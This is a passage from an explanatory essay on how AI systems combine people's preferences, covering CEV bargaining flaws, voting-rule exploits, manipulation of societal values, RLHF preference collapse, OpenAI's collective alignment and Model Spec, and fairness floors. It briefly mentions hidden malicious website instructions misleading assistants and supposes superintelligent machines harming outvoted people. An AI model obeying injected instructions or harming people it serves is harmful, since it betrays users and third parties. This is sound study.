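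How much the 1% would get depends on how the parties split the gains from agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the Nash bargaining solution, which raises each party's gain over the disagreement point to the power of that party's weight, then picks the outcome that maximises the product. Here the machine would maximise (u₉₉ − d₉₉)^0.99 × (u₁ − d₁)^0.01, where u is what a group gets and d is its disagreement point. The table assumes that the 99% value resources in proportion to the share they get, and that the 1% value having all the resources as much as they value the hell.

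| Value of the 1%'s favourite outcome to the others | Others' disagreement point | Most that the 1% could demand | Share of resources for the 1% in a Nash bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1% of resources | 1% |
| −10 | 0.89 | 11% of resources | 1.1% |
| −100 | −0.01 | All resources | 2% |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | All resources, plus some harm to the others | 11% |
| −10,000 | −99.01 | All resources, plus much more harm | All |

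At −100, the 1% can demand everything, but a Nash bargain would only double their share. The bargain would give them everything once the hell was about 10,000 times as bad as the good world is good. That isn't very reassuring, since a superintelligence could presumably design such a hell.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on the Arbital article, calling it more than enough reason not to bargain from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. Cederborg writes in a forum profile that nobody noticed it for over a decade. That is correct counting from Bostrom's post, but Arbital applied the idea to people only in 2016. The flaw hardly matters for Bostrom's original purpose, because moral theories seldom include the goal of making other moral theories suffer, while many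 people believe that heretics deserve to suffer.

The concession applies to the random dictator but not to CEV as a whole. A designer could choose a different disagreement point, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention "doing nothing" as one candidate. The fanatics could then no longer use the prospect of hell as leverage. But starving people would starve without a deal, while comfortable people would have less to gain from one and could hold out for better terms.

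### Repairs that let someone else win

Cederborg's later essay, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), considers other repairs, including one that keeps the lottery but forbids any option that makes someone worse off. In a group of billions, every option, including leaving things alone, makes someone worse off, so the delegates would have nothing to vote on.

Dropping the lottery brings back majority rule. Many voting rules meet the Condorcet criterion, which requires an option to win if it beats every other option head to head. If 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice for the machine to hurt the other 49% as much as possible, that option wins every contest by 51 to 49. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cared wouldn't risk a civil war over it, but a superintelligence would remove that risk, so even a mild preference would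 be enough.

Another option is to add up everyone's preferences after rescaling them to have the same variance, a measure of spread. This stops people from gaining influence just by using bigger numbers, but they can still gain it by concentrating their scores on one option. Cederborg imagines a man called Bob who gives a score of 1 to exactly one design for the machine's successor and 0 to all the rest. If there are n possible designs, Bob's scores have a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so after they are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, his favourite beats every other design by about √n. For someone whose scores are spread evenly, the gap between the best and worst designs is only about 3.5.

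Once there are about 8 × 10²⁰ designs to choose from, Bob therefore outvotes 8 billion such people, even in favour of the design they all like least. Seventy yes-or-no choices about the design would produce more than that. Few people are anything like Bob, but the scheme fails if even one is, and a company could deliberately build a digital mind with his preferences. Limits on copying digital minds wouldn't prevent this, since the company would need only one.

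### A say over what others want for you

Cederborg thinks these schemes share one underlying fault. Each forms the machine's preferences about an ordinary man, Steve, from the wishes of billions of people, and Steve has almost no influence over the result. A very clever machine that wants to hurt him will get around most constraints, so what it wants for him matters most to him. Cederborg requires that each person have meaningful influence over which preferences the machine adopts about them.

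The 2023 essay gives a sample rule under which the machine ignores a preference about Steve unless the preference shows concern for his well-being or he approves of counting it. The fanatics' wish to punish him meets neither condition, so their delegates have nothing to threaten him with.

A machine that meets this condition can't always do what the group wants. Cederborg gives the example of Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to remain someone who likes doing so. Everyone else wants the machine to change him, and each of them feels as strongly as he does. Nobody disagrees about anything else or has any view about personal freedom. Serving the group would mean changing Dave, but a machine that meets the condition will leave him alone. The example proves that the two aims can conflict, but not how often they would. Most real groups care about freedom and would probably leave him alone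 too.

Cederborg suspects that people trust AI run by a group because they imagine that humanity already has a will, which would object if a method of combining people's wishes hurt someone. But billions of people who disagree have no single will until a designer picks such a method, and each method creates a different one. Following an entity's will can also be bad for its parts, even when the will is read correctly. For example, a man who wants to move his mind to a computer may be content for every cell in his body to die.

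Rovner asked for nearly the same thing as Cederborg in 2004, with the words "over themselves". Yudkowsky's answer to Rovner would also apply to Cederborg, but the fanatics make it less convincing, because a collective process could do something worse than extinction before anyone had the chance to replace it.

The condition is hard to state precisely, however, because it requires defining when a preference is "about" a person. Someone can wish for a new dam without mentioning the farmer whose land it would flood. If only preferences that refer to her count, the machine can ruin her as a side effect. If every preference that affects her counts, each person can veto almost anything, and the machine again has no permissible options.

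The sample rule's exception for concern is also broad. Dave's neighbours may believe that cracking his knuckles will damage his joints, and a missionary may believe that only forced conversion can save Steve from hell. Both show concern, so the machine would count their wishes whether or not Dave and Steve approve. Requiring approval every time would fix this, but somebody would have to approve on behalf of babies. The rule also covers only people the machine already counts, so it would not protect the artificial people in Arbital's scenario. Cederborg presents the condition as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

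One reader replied that developers will probably build machines that follow instructions, and that developers would rather serve their own goals than everybody's. Cederborg answered that, according to Arbital itself, a limited AI is expected to come first and CEV afterwards. Governments that had paused AI development might also settle on a group-run machine because they could all accept it.

### Changing the voters

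So far, the machine has counted real people's real wishes correctly. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, looks at how someone could change the people or their wishes. He defines manipulation broadly, as any action that shifts society's combined values in a direction that the person acting prefers. His examples fall under the three decisions that every scheme has to make:

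| Decision | Manipulating the design | Manipulating the system in use |
|---|---|---|
| Who has standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| How to measure values | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to assimilate |
| How to combine values | Gerrymander | None, since Baum treats hacking the count as a change to the design |

Gerrymandering can defeat a majority without taking anyone's vote away. Suppose nine people prefer X and six prefer Y, and the designer sorts them into three districts of five. If one district contains five supporters of X, and the other two each contain two supporters of X and three of Y, then Y wins two of the three districts.

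Designers may be able to get the result they want without doing anything that looks improper. Several ways of granting standing or combining values are ethically defensible, so designers can work out which one produces that result and defend it on principle. Baum compares this to the sham elections that authoritarian governments hold to look legitimate. Outsiders can also interfere by hacking the system or deceiving its designers.

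If a scheme counts only living people, a group can gain influence by killing its rivals. Baum imagines one country that invests in AI and another that invests in weapons. The first builds a powerful machine and gives standing to every living human. The second kills everyone in the first, and the machine then follows the values of the survivors. The attacker might miscalculate and destroy itself. Governments planned for nuclear war for decades before scientists discovered that it could cause a nuclear winter, which would hurt the attacker as well.

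Past killings have changed who would be counted. Baum argues that without genocide, Indigenous peoples would be a much larger share of humanity today, and perhaps a large majority in the Americas, although imported diseases make the numbers hard to estimate. He says Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations for their own sake. If so, a machine that counted every living person equally would give both less weight than it would have without the genocide, and Baum says this amounts to accepting that "might makes right".

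CEV might correct for some kinds of manipulation. Someone who had been forced to assimilate might reject his new values if he knew more, though the machine would also model him growing up further among the people who had assimilated him. CEV can't correct for killing, because it doesn't count the dead. Counting everyone who was alive when the project was announced would remove much of the motive for killing, but the machine would then have to infer the values of anyone who had died since.

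Manipulation in Baum's sense can be good. Teaching ethics changes people's values, and the campaign for women's suffrage changed who had standing. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good manipulation from bad, and Baum considers three possible sources for one.

A society's existing collective decisions are one possible source of rules against harming members. They prohibit murder wherever a society has voted to outlaw it, but a dictatorship's laws don't come from any vote. Designers could instead judge an action by whether it makes the scheme better or worse at granting standing, measuring values or combining them. By this test, stopping a woman from voting is wrong because her values then go uncounted. If only the living have standing, though, the test doesn't condemn killing her, since the scheme still counts everyone it is supposed to count. Only an ethical theory that doesn't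 depend on collective choice condemns the killing in every case.

The standard can't come from the aggregate, because the standard helps determine the aggregate. If the designers asked people whether a massacre should affect the count, only the survivors could answer, and they might well approve of the majority the massacre gave them.

As one possible solution, Baum suggests a hybrid in which the machine would mainly maximise the total of good experience, and would follow people's combined values wherever that didn't reduce the total by much. Killing millions of people to win a vote would usually reduce it a great deal. But a majority might reject this theory even after reflection, in which case the designers would be imposing it on them, which Yudkowsky refused to do with rights. Baum points out that people could also manipulate this standard by changing how intensely some beings can feel.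 Anyone who could build one of Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries could do this easily.

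## Which groups current AI systems leave out

Companies already combine people's preferences when they train chatbots on human ratings. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a firm letter to a tenant who is behind on the rent. The chatbot's developer paid raters to compare pairs of answers to requests like this one, and most raters preferred the harsher letters because those did more of what the landlord wanted. Some of the raters may have been tenants themselves, but they were judging how well each letter served the landlord. The tenant who receives the letter had no say in how the chatbot was trained to write it.

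### Where a group can drop out

Developers often recruit raters through an online marketplace for paid tasks, which leaves out anyone who isn't on it. A sample can also miss small groups by chance. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 0.1% of the population.

Raters have to understand the answers they rate. If a developer collects ratings only in English, someone who speaks only Quechua can't contribute, even if the finished chatbot works well in Quechua.

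Raters usually compare answers that a model wrote, so they can choose only among the views in those answers. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which the preferences of 21 leading models varied much less than those of 15,000 people in five countries. If neither answer reflects a rater's view, she has to pick the one she minds less, and the data record only that she preferred it.

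The developer usually pools all the ratings, regardless of who gave them, to train a reward model that scores answers. If men and women disagree about what is insulting, the reward model learns either a single compromise or the view of whichever group supplied more ratings. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, and also writes rules for it that can override the raters' preferences.

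### Seventy raters against thirty

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 70 of them prefer A. In the standard model of choice, the probability that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. To reproduce the 70%, the reward model learns d = ln(70/30), or about 0.85. At this stage, anyone who saw the two scores could still work out that 30% of the raters disagreed.

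*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) proves that a chatbot that matches these odds has the same effect on people's welfare as a lottery that picks a rater at random for each question and gives the answer that rater prefers. If 70% of raters prefer answer A, the lottery gives A 70% of the time. The proof assumes that people's preferences are weighted sums of measurable features of the answers, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the raters saw. The lottery resembles Bostrom's random dictator, but the raters don't bargain over it, so nobody can extract concessions by wanting something terrible.

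But a chatbot that gives the lower-scoring answer 30% of the time doesn't score as well as developers want. Training it harder towards high scores in effect multiplies d by some factor k.

| k | How often the chatbot answers A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 5 | 98.6% |
| 10 | 99.98% |

At k = 10, the thirty raters get their preferred answer about once in 4,800 questions. If the developer sets the chatbot to always give its most likely answer, they never get it, and they wouldn't even if the raters had split 51 to 49. Ali and colleagues call the extreme case, in which training disregards a minority's preferences, "preference collapse."

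Always giving the majority's preferred answer isn't obviously wrong. Suppose seventy of a hundred raters prefer answer A, thirty prefer answer B, and each gains one point from getting the preferred answer instead of the other one. Compared with a coin toss, a chatbot that answers A 70% of the time leaves each of the seventy 0.2 points better off and each of the thirty 0.2 points worse off, for a total gain of 8 points. Always answering A raises the individual gains and losses to 0.5 points and the total gain to 20. If the question is how chatty an answer should be, the thirty can probably accept the loss.

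Outvoted raters have a stronger complaint if the same people lose on every question, or if a question matters much more to them than to the majority, as it might to the Jewish raters whom other raters outvoted on antisemitic tropes. Choosing between two answers records which one a rater prefers, but not how strongly.

### An experiment with 1,095 raters

Ali and colleagues tested how much it matters whose ratings a developer uses and how the developer handles disagreement between raters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated each answer on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filters so that some would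 be offensive.

People who rated the same answer gave it different scores about 85% of the time. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Members of the same group also often disagreed about toxicity. Agreement within each group ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A developer who recruits more women will get more of the views that are common among women, but any one woman's views may still differ from those of the women recruited.

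The researchers then trained seven language models on different selections of these ratings. They used another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the results for toxicity and emotional awareness. A gap of 0.01 in the table is one percentage point.

| What the researchers varied | Quality scored | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping every rating, or only unanimous ones | Toxicity | 0.203 |
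| Training method (DPO or GRPO) | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| Keeping every rating, or taking a majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| Liberal or conservative raters | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| White or Black raters | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Five-point or yes-or-no ratings | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| Female or male raters | Toxicity | 0.035 |

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model write several answers and rewards those that score above their average. In each comparison of technical choices, including DPO versus GRPO, the first option reduced toxicity more. Models trained on ratings from liberal or white raters showed more emotional awareness, and models trained on women's ratings were less toxic.

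The handling of raters' disagreements mattered more than the choice of raters, though both had an effect. Part of this may come from the amount of data, because raters all agreed on only about 15% of the answers. Averaging reduces several ratings to one, as a majority vote does, yet it cut toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping all ratings (0.242) and more than the majority vote (0.158). The majority vote probably did worse mainly because it discards dissent. If two people find an answer harmless and a third finds it vile, the average score rises a bit, but the majority vote records only "harmless".

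The researchers didn't ask women whether they preferred the model trained on women's ratings, or conservatives whether they preferred theirs, so we don't know whether any group was happier with the result. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, and its agreement with human experts was reasonably good at 85%. But if a group finds an answer acceptable and the scoring model rates it toxic, giving that group more influence counts as a failure. The sample also included too few conservatives, older people and gender minorities, and both countries are rich and Western.

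### Asking the public about the rules

Developers have also consulted the public about what the rules should be. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Liao, Durmus and colleagues (2024) describe a process at Anthropic for collecting principles from the public and training a model on them. They wanted people to help shape the systems that affect them, much as the all-affected principle would require. But their process begins by identifying a target population, so someone has to solve the boundary problem before the public is consulted.

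In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, leaving an average of fewer than 40 people for each of the other countries. Participants could explain their choices in their own language, but they had to be able to read English, which most of the world's people can't do.

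Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave reasons. They did this without reading the Spec. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The model's rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time, although OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec.

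An average agreement of 80% with OpenAI's Model Spec could mean that everyone disagrees with it on a fifth of the questions, or that a fifth of the people disagree with it on all of them. The second would be much more worrying, because the same people would lose every time. OpenAI found that the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This suggests that disagreement depends a good deal on the topic, but the same people may still have disagreed on all three.

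Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. According to *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), from the AI news site LLMBase, OpenAI decided to allow political content for broad audiences but didn't adopt proposals on tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI explained that participants had judged single answers without considering wider effects, such as mass political manipulation.

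This seems a fair reason to overrule the participants, since a campaign that targets millions of voters also affects people who never asked the chatbot for anything. But OpenAI was then speaking for people who hadn't chosen it to do so. Participants also had less influence than voters do. OpenAI weighed their preferences alongside its product plans and safety policy, was less willing to change its higher-ranking rules, and didn't check with them that the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* later described collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of AI. A thousand people can reveal a widespread complaint, but they have little control if the company decides which complaints to act on.

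### What the rules say about everyone else

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, reorganised the company's rules around five values: "faithfulness to human intent", "human agency", honesty and openness, doing as little harm as possible, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Third parties give no orders, but the model should consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions and the circumstances of "those affected". That could help the tenant, for example by keeping bogus legal threats out of the landlord's letter.

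OpenAI gives outsiders something like the protected interests discussed for animals. How well this protects them depends partly on who can override it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the previous one and found that the absolute prohibitions hadn't changed. But OpenAI had moved a principle about controlling and communicating side effects from the "root" level, which only the Spec can set, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz was sad about the move, though it may make little practical difference given what users could already do. OpenAI also dropped a section on loving humanity when it cut style guidance, and Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity isn't a matter of style.

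Third parties also appear in the rules as a threat. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed the risk that someone might mislead the assistant, for instance with malicious instructions hidden in a website. Mowshowitz reports that manipulation by third parties is now a separate category. The precaution is sensible, since an assistant that obeyed every web page would be useless. But if a landlord has an AI agent handle an entire dispute with a tenant, the tenant can give the agent information but can't tell it to stop.

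The new Spec also rejects, even for users, the step that defines CEV, which is treating a prediction of what someone would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, a model may point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't act as if he has already decided against it. This avoids overruling people in the name of their better selves, but it also means that outsiders can't rely on those better selves for protection. In Yudkowsky's example, CEV protects Steve because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan to kill him. A model that follows the actual Fred has to refuse on the grounds that killing is harmful, and it needs a rule that covers the case.

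OpenAI's names for the five values mention humans twice but never mention animals. "Those affected" may or may not include hens, so a farmer who asks a model for the cheapest legal cage may get an answer that doesn't mention what living in it is like for a hen. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more weight on character and virtue. A model with good character might consider the hen's welfare without a rule about hens, if the training worked and its idea of good character includes concern for them.

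Training may also lag behind the rules. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports OpenAI as saying that its current models don't yet fully reflect its new Model Spec.

### Repairs for the outvoted

The simplest way to help the thirty raters is to stop training at k = 1, so that the chatbot's answers match the spread of people's views. The chatbot would then give the thirty their preferred answer three times in ten, but at random, regardless of who was asking. Matching the spread of views is also a poor rule for questions of fact. If 30% of raters believe a myth about vaccines, the chatbot shouldn't repeat it 30% of the time.

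Ali and colleagues mention other proposals, including models that offer several reasonable answers or can adopt a particular perspective. These help users, who can pick the answer or perspective they want, but do little for anyone else. A chatbot that adapted more closely to a landlord might be worse for their tenant.

A developer could instead maximise the satisfaction of the worst-off group. Wojtowicz and colleagues mention one such method, MaxMin-RLHF, and propose an alternative that maximises total satisfaction but sets a floor below which no person or group may fall.

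Suppose the same 100 raters face two questions. On both, the seventy gain one point from getting A instead of B. The thirty prefer B, by one point on the first question and by two on the second. The last three columns compare people's satisfaction with what it would be if a coin toss decided each question.

| Goal | First question | Second question | Each of the seventy | Each of the thirty | Average |
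|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Always A | Always A | +1.00 | −1.50 | +0.25 |
| Highest total, with neither group below the coin toss | Always A | B 75% of the time | +0.25 | 0 | +0.18 |
| Best result for the worse-off group | Always A | B 83% of the time | +0.17 | +0.17 | +0.17 |

The floor protects the thirty on the question they care about most and leaves the other question to the seventy. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a floor always has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In this example, the thirty get a combined weight of 0.35 instead of 0.30, while the seventy stay at 0.70. This small change makes a large improvement, but a developer could hardly have guessed the right weight without doing the calculation.

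Researchers tested the method on preferences about chatbot answers from 2,387 people. Some people did worse than they would have if the chatbot had chosen its answers at random, both under ordinary training on pooled ratings and when the gowas the highest total satisfaction. Setting a floor on how badly anyone could do removed those losses but lowered average satisfaction, and a higher floor lowered it more. The researchers calculated these results from preferences they had estimated from people's choices, with each answer reduced to 15 features. They didn't retrain a chatbot to see whether people liked it better.

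Nearly all the loss came from including a few people with unusual preferences, and everyone else would gain from leaving those people out. A developer who promises a floor therefore has a motive not to recruit the people who need it most. Another limit the researchers describe would make this worse. It caps how much everyone else may lose by including one person, and reduces the weight of anyone who exceeds the cap. The same mathematics can thus protect someone with unusual preferences or reduce her influence, depending on which limit the developer chooses.

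Floors also protect bad preferences. Someone who enjoys seeing the chatbot insult immigrants is worse off when it doesn't, so a floor at the level of a coin toss entitles him to some insulting answers, or to compensation on other questions. Maximising the satisfaction of the worst-off group makes this problem worse, because one group that is very hard to please can determine the whole result. The developer also has to decide what counts as a group. Protecting women on average could leave many women as badly off as before, because people within each group disagreed so much in Ali and colleagues' data.

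### How far a sample can reach

All these methods need enough ratings to find out what people want. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, works out how many. He treats alignment as a kind of representative democracy in which a system sees only a sample of pairs, each consisting of one person's opinion on one issue, and has to act for the whole population on every issue. In the simplest case, every issue is a yes-or-no question. For the sample to match the population to within an error ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of pairs must be at least

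(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

where c is a constant and V measures how flexible the system is. More exactly, V is the largest number of yes-or-no questions on which the system could give every possible combination of answers. Halving the error takes slightly more than four times as many opinions, and a more flexible system needs more because it can fit the quirks of the people who happened to be in the sample. The formula assumes independent draws, so friends who share their opinions tell the system less than strangers would.

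Qiu proves that, with enough opinions, a majority vote of the sample comes close to the best result available for the population, where "best" means agreeing with as many people as possible on as many issues as possible. Suppose the same 70 people out of 100 take one side on every issue and the other 30 take the opposite side. A system that always sides with the 70 scores 70%, while one that gives each side's answer in proportion to its support scores 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). Perfect sampling therefore ensures that the 30 are asked for their opinions, but they still lose on every issue because they are a minority.

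Qiu shows that Arrow's impossibility theorem largely carries over to samples of opinions when issues have three or more possible outcomes. No method can reliably meet three requirements at once: respect unanimous preferences, rank two outcomes using only people's views of those two, and settle on an answer whenever the population isn't evenly split. This holds if the system can produce any combination of rankings, and in many cases where it can't. Collecting more opinions doesn't help, because the requirements themselves conflict.

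In Qiu's framework, the designer must also supply a weighting for the importance of issues, which determines how often each one appears in the sample. If the weighting reflects how often users ask about something, a question that comes up once in a million conversations gets almost no weight, even if it concerns whether the chatbot helps a violent man find his former wife.

The guarantee covers only the population that the developer sampled from. Even if a developer recruited raters from every country and language in perfect proportion and kept all their disagreements, the raters would still be people who were alive and old enough to rate answers when the survey ran. A six-month-old baby, a hen and someone born in 2150 would have no ratings in the data. The tenant might have some if the developer recruited her, but she would have been judging how well letters served the landlords who sent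 them.

Wojtowicz and colleagues' floors could in principle cover some of these beings, because the calculation needs only an estimate of what each one wants, which doesn't have to come from a rating. A developer could include tenants or hens in the calculation and set a floor for them. A proxy would have to supply the estimate, but for many questions that wouldn't be hard, since tenants don't want to be lied to about their legal rights and hens don't want to be in pain.

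Besides chatbot answers, the tests used people's choices about who should get a donated kidney, where to send surplus food, and whom a self-driving car should hit if it can't avoid hitting someone. They measured the satisfaction of the people who made those choices. A patient who doesn't get the kidney appears in the calculation only as a list of features that other people had preferences about.

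## Whether people's concern for one another brings everyone in

A patient who needs a kidney may never have answered a survey about donated organs, but her sister, who wants her to live, may have. The sister's friends want the sister to be happy, so they have some reason to want the patient to live too. If concern passes from person to person like this, an AI that follows only a few people's values might end up looking after everyone, and it would matter much less who has standing.

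### How preferences might interlock

ChrisHallquist (2013), in *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?*, asked users of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, why so many of them had misread Yudkowsky's essays on the nature of morality. When the replies turned to CEV, the commenter Ishaan wrote that whoever controls the extrapolation has a strong incentive to include only their own values, since nobody can want humanity's CEV more than their own. A commenter whose account no longer exists replied that this depends on how closely people's lives are connected.

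The anonymous commenter used vaccination as an example. Past a certain point, the easiest way to protect your family is to protect everyone, because your family will meet other people, who will meet others. The commenter said that as the number of links between any two people falls towards zero, the social part of one person's extrapolated volition approaches the CEV of the whole species. The commenter didn't claim that people are wholly altruistic, and left open whether the social part would outweigh the personal part, which might include a wish to conquer the world.

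The limit can't literally be reached, because two different people are always at least one link apart. A short distance doesn't guarantee concern either, since a village where everyone knows everyone can be full of feuds. The example also mixes two reasons for helping strangers. Vaccinating them protects your children only because diseases spread, and a superintelligence could presumably make your children immune without protecting anyone else. Strangers would then depend on your concern for them or for somebody who cares about them.

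Ishaan answered that your own extrapolated volition already contains all your kindness, so humanity's CEV can at best be equally good by your values. That is true by definition, but it doesn't defeat the argument. If the two were equally good, one person's volition would be enough. Ishaan's point does mean that outsiders get exactly as much as the members' concern provides.

Others have claimed that CEV doesn't need to cover everyone. A commenter on the essay *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* predicts that extrapolating the commenter's own brain would give the same final answers as extrapolating all human brains. One reason is that this brain would probably prefer a CEV that takes everyone into account, which the machine could then run. The other is that the universe has so many resources that one person's selfish wishes would be satisfied almost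 at once, leaving the rest for other minds.

The first reason doesn't depend on chains of concern. Like the hope that a small mob would, on reflection, let everyone else in, it is a bet on the members' character, which nobody outside can check beforehand. The second reason seems stronger, because even members who care only weakly about others could give them enormous resources once they have all they want for themselves. But it doesn't help anyone the members are indifferent or hostile to, and it doesn't apply to members who want the whole world to be a certain way.

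In a thread called *What? You want to include the evil Chinese in your CEV??*, one participant credits Isaac_Davis with the point that a true CEV might not depend much on which country it starts from. The participant worries more about cruder methods, such as ordinary democracy, where leaving out the Chinese could produce more parochial results and give China more reason to fear an American AI. The argument is therefore weaker for the cruder systems that someone might build in a hurry.

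Some forum users would go further and extrapolate only the AI team's volition, arguing that a small trusted group is more reliable and that its volition would respect everyone anyway. A critic replied that if the team's volition were that similar to humanity's, using it wouldn't be safer. Anyone who thinks it safer must expect humanity's CEV to contain something they would hate. Supporters can still argue that a few minds are easier to model accurately, but they can't also claim that outsiders lose nothing by being excluded.

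### Writing concern as numbers

A simple model makes it possible to check how far concern travels. Let s be a list of how well each person's own life is going, and let u be a list of how satisfied each person is overall. W is a table of concern weights, where each row shows how much one person's satisfaction depends on everybody else's. Then

u = s + Wu

In words, my satisfaction is my own interests plus a share of the satisfaction of the people I care about. Their satisfaction depends on the people *they* care about, possibly including me, so u appears on both sides. Solving for it gives

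u = (I − W)⁻¹s

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. *Affective interdependence and welfare* (2023) uses the same inverse to turn people's "base utilities" into their final well-being. It is also the sum of an endless series, s + Ws + W²s + W³s and so on. The first term is people's own interests, the second adds the interests of those they care about, the third adds friends of friends, and each later term goes one link further.

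The series has a finite sum only if each round of concern eventually becomes weaker than the one before. This is guaranteed if each person's weights on others, ignoring minus signs, add up to less than one. I − W is then a dominant-diagonal matrix, meaning that the diagonal entry in each row is larger than the others combined, again ignoring minus signs. Bergstrom's *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (1999) uses the theory of such matrices to work out when utilities that depend on one another give each person a single ranking of outcomes.

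The model can fail even when people care about each other to an ordinary degree. Suppose the four members of a family each weight the other three at a half, so that each person's weights add up to 1.5. If everyone's own life improves by one point, the change in each person's overall welfare, u, is given by u = 1 + 1.5u. The solution is −2, so an improvement in everyone's life makes the whole family worse off. The model also fails for two people who hate each other enough. For two people, *Affective interdependence and welfare* requires 1 − ab to be positive, where a and b are their weights on each other. Weights of 1.2 each and −1.2 each both fail, since ab is 1.44 either way.

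Another version of the model avoids this by applying the weights to other people's own interests instead of their overall satisfaction. In *Altruism Design in Networked Public Goods Games* (2021), for example, a player cares about what other players get for themselves, but not about the pleasure they take in anyone else's success. Amirali Salehi-Abari and Craig Boutilier, who studied voting among people who care about one another, called this version "local" and the version that passes concern on "global". *Empathic network learning for multi-expert emergency decision-making under incomplete and inconsistent information* (2025) applies both versions to panels of experts and infers the links between the experts from incomplete information. In that paper, "empathy" means that one expert's preferences influence another's, which needn't involve kindness.

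The claim that concern reaches everyone through friends of friends depends on the global version. In the local version, a friend of a friend gets nothing unless you care about her yourself.

### Four people

Suppose an AI maximises the total satisfaction of two members, A and B, who weight each other at 0.3. B also weights C, who isn't a member, at 0.2. Nobody cares about D. To keep things simple, C and D care about nobody else. The equations are:

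- u(A) = s(A) + 0.3u(B)
- u(B) = s(B) + 0.3u(A) + 0.2u(C)
- u(C) = s(C)
- u(D) = s(D)

Solving them and adding up the members' satisfaction gives 1.43s(A) + 1.43s(B) + 0.29s(C) + 0s(D). A quicker way to get the same numbers is to calculate each person's total weight directly. This is one if they are a member and zero if they aren't, plus a share of the total weight of everyone who cares about them. C gets 0.2 of B's 1.43, which is 0.29.

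| Person | Only A and B are members | Only A and B are members, and B weights C at −0.2 | All four are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| B | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| C | 0.29 | −0.29 | 1.29 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

C counts one fifth as much as a member, so the AI would take a point from C whenever that gave a member more than a fifth of a point. It would take anything from D. If B dislikes C, hurting C raises the total.

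Membership helps C and D a lot, but it doesn't make the four equal. People whom others love still count for more, so D has standing but counts the least.

### Where the chain breaks

D has a weight of zero because no member cares about D, either directly or through other people. D may love A, but concern gives weight only to the person who receives it. If D were one of a hundred people who loved one another, all hundred would still have a weight of zero unless some member cared about at least one of them. The Sentinelese may be close to this position, apart from whatever general goodwill outsiders feel towards them.

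Other people's actions can harm someone who is isolated. *Altruism Design in Networked Public Goods Games* starts from the observation that the people someone's actions affect may not be the people that person cares about. Exhaust from Baum's fast car drifts towards whoever lives by the road, whether or not the driver knows them.

Concern weakens quickly with distance. If each person gives the next a weight of 0.3, someone six links away along a single path gets 0.3⁶, or about 0.0007. Having more friends needn't help distant people, because the series converges only if concern doesn't grow from one round to the next. If each person's weights add up to 0.3 across all their friends, everyone six links away shares a total of about 0.0007.

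The argument is much stronger if people care about others nearly as much as the model allows. If each person's weights add up to 0.9, more than half of the weight in one person's satisfaction comes through chains of six or more links, though some of those chains loop back. As the sum approaches one, everybody's satisfaction increasingly depends on the same mixture of everybody's interests, provided that chains of concern lead from each person to every other. This is probably the best way to rescue the anonymous commenter's limit. It requires very strong concern, but social distance doesn't have to shrink. Even then, the mixture favours people who attract a lot of concern, and D gets no weight because no chain leads to D.

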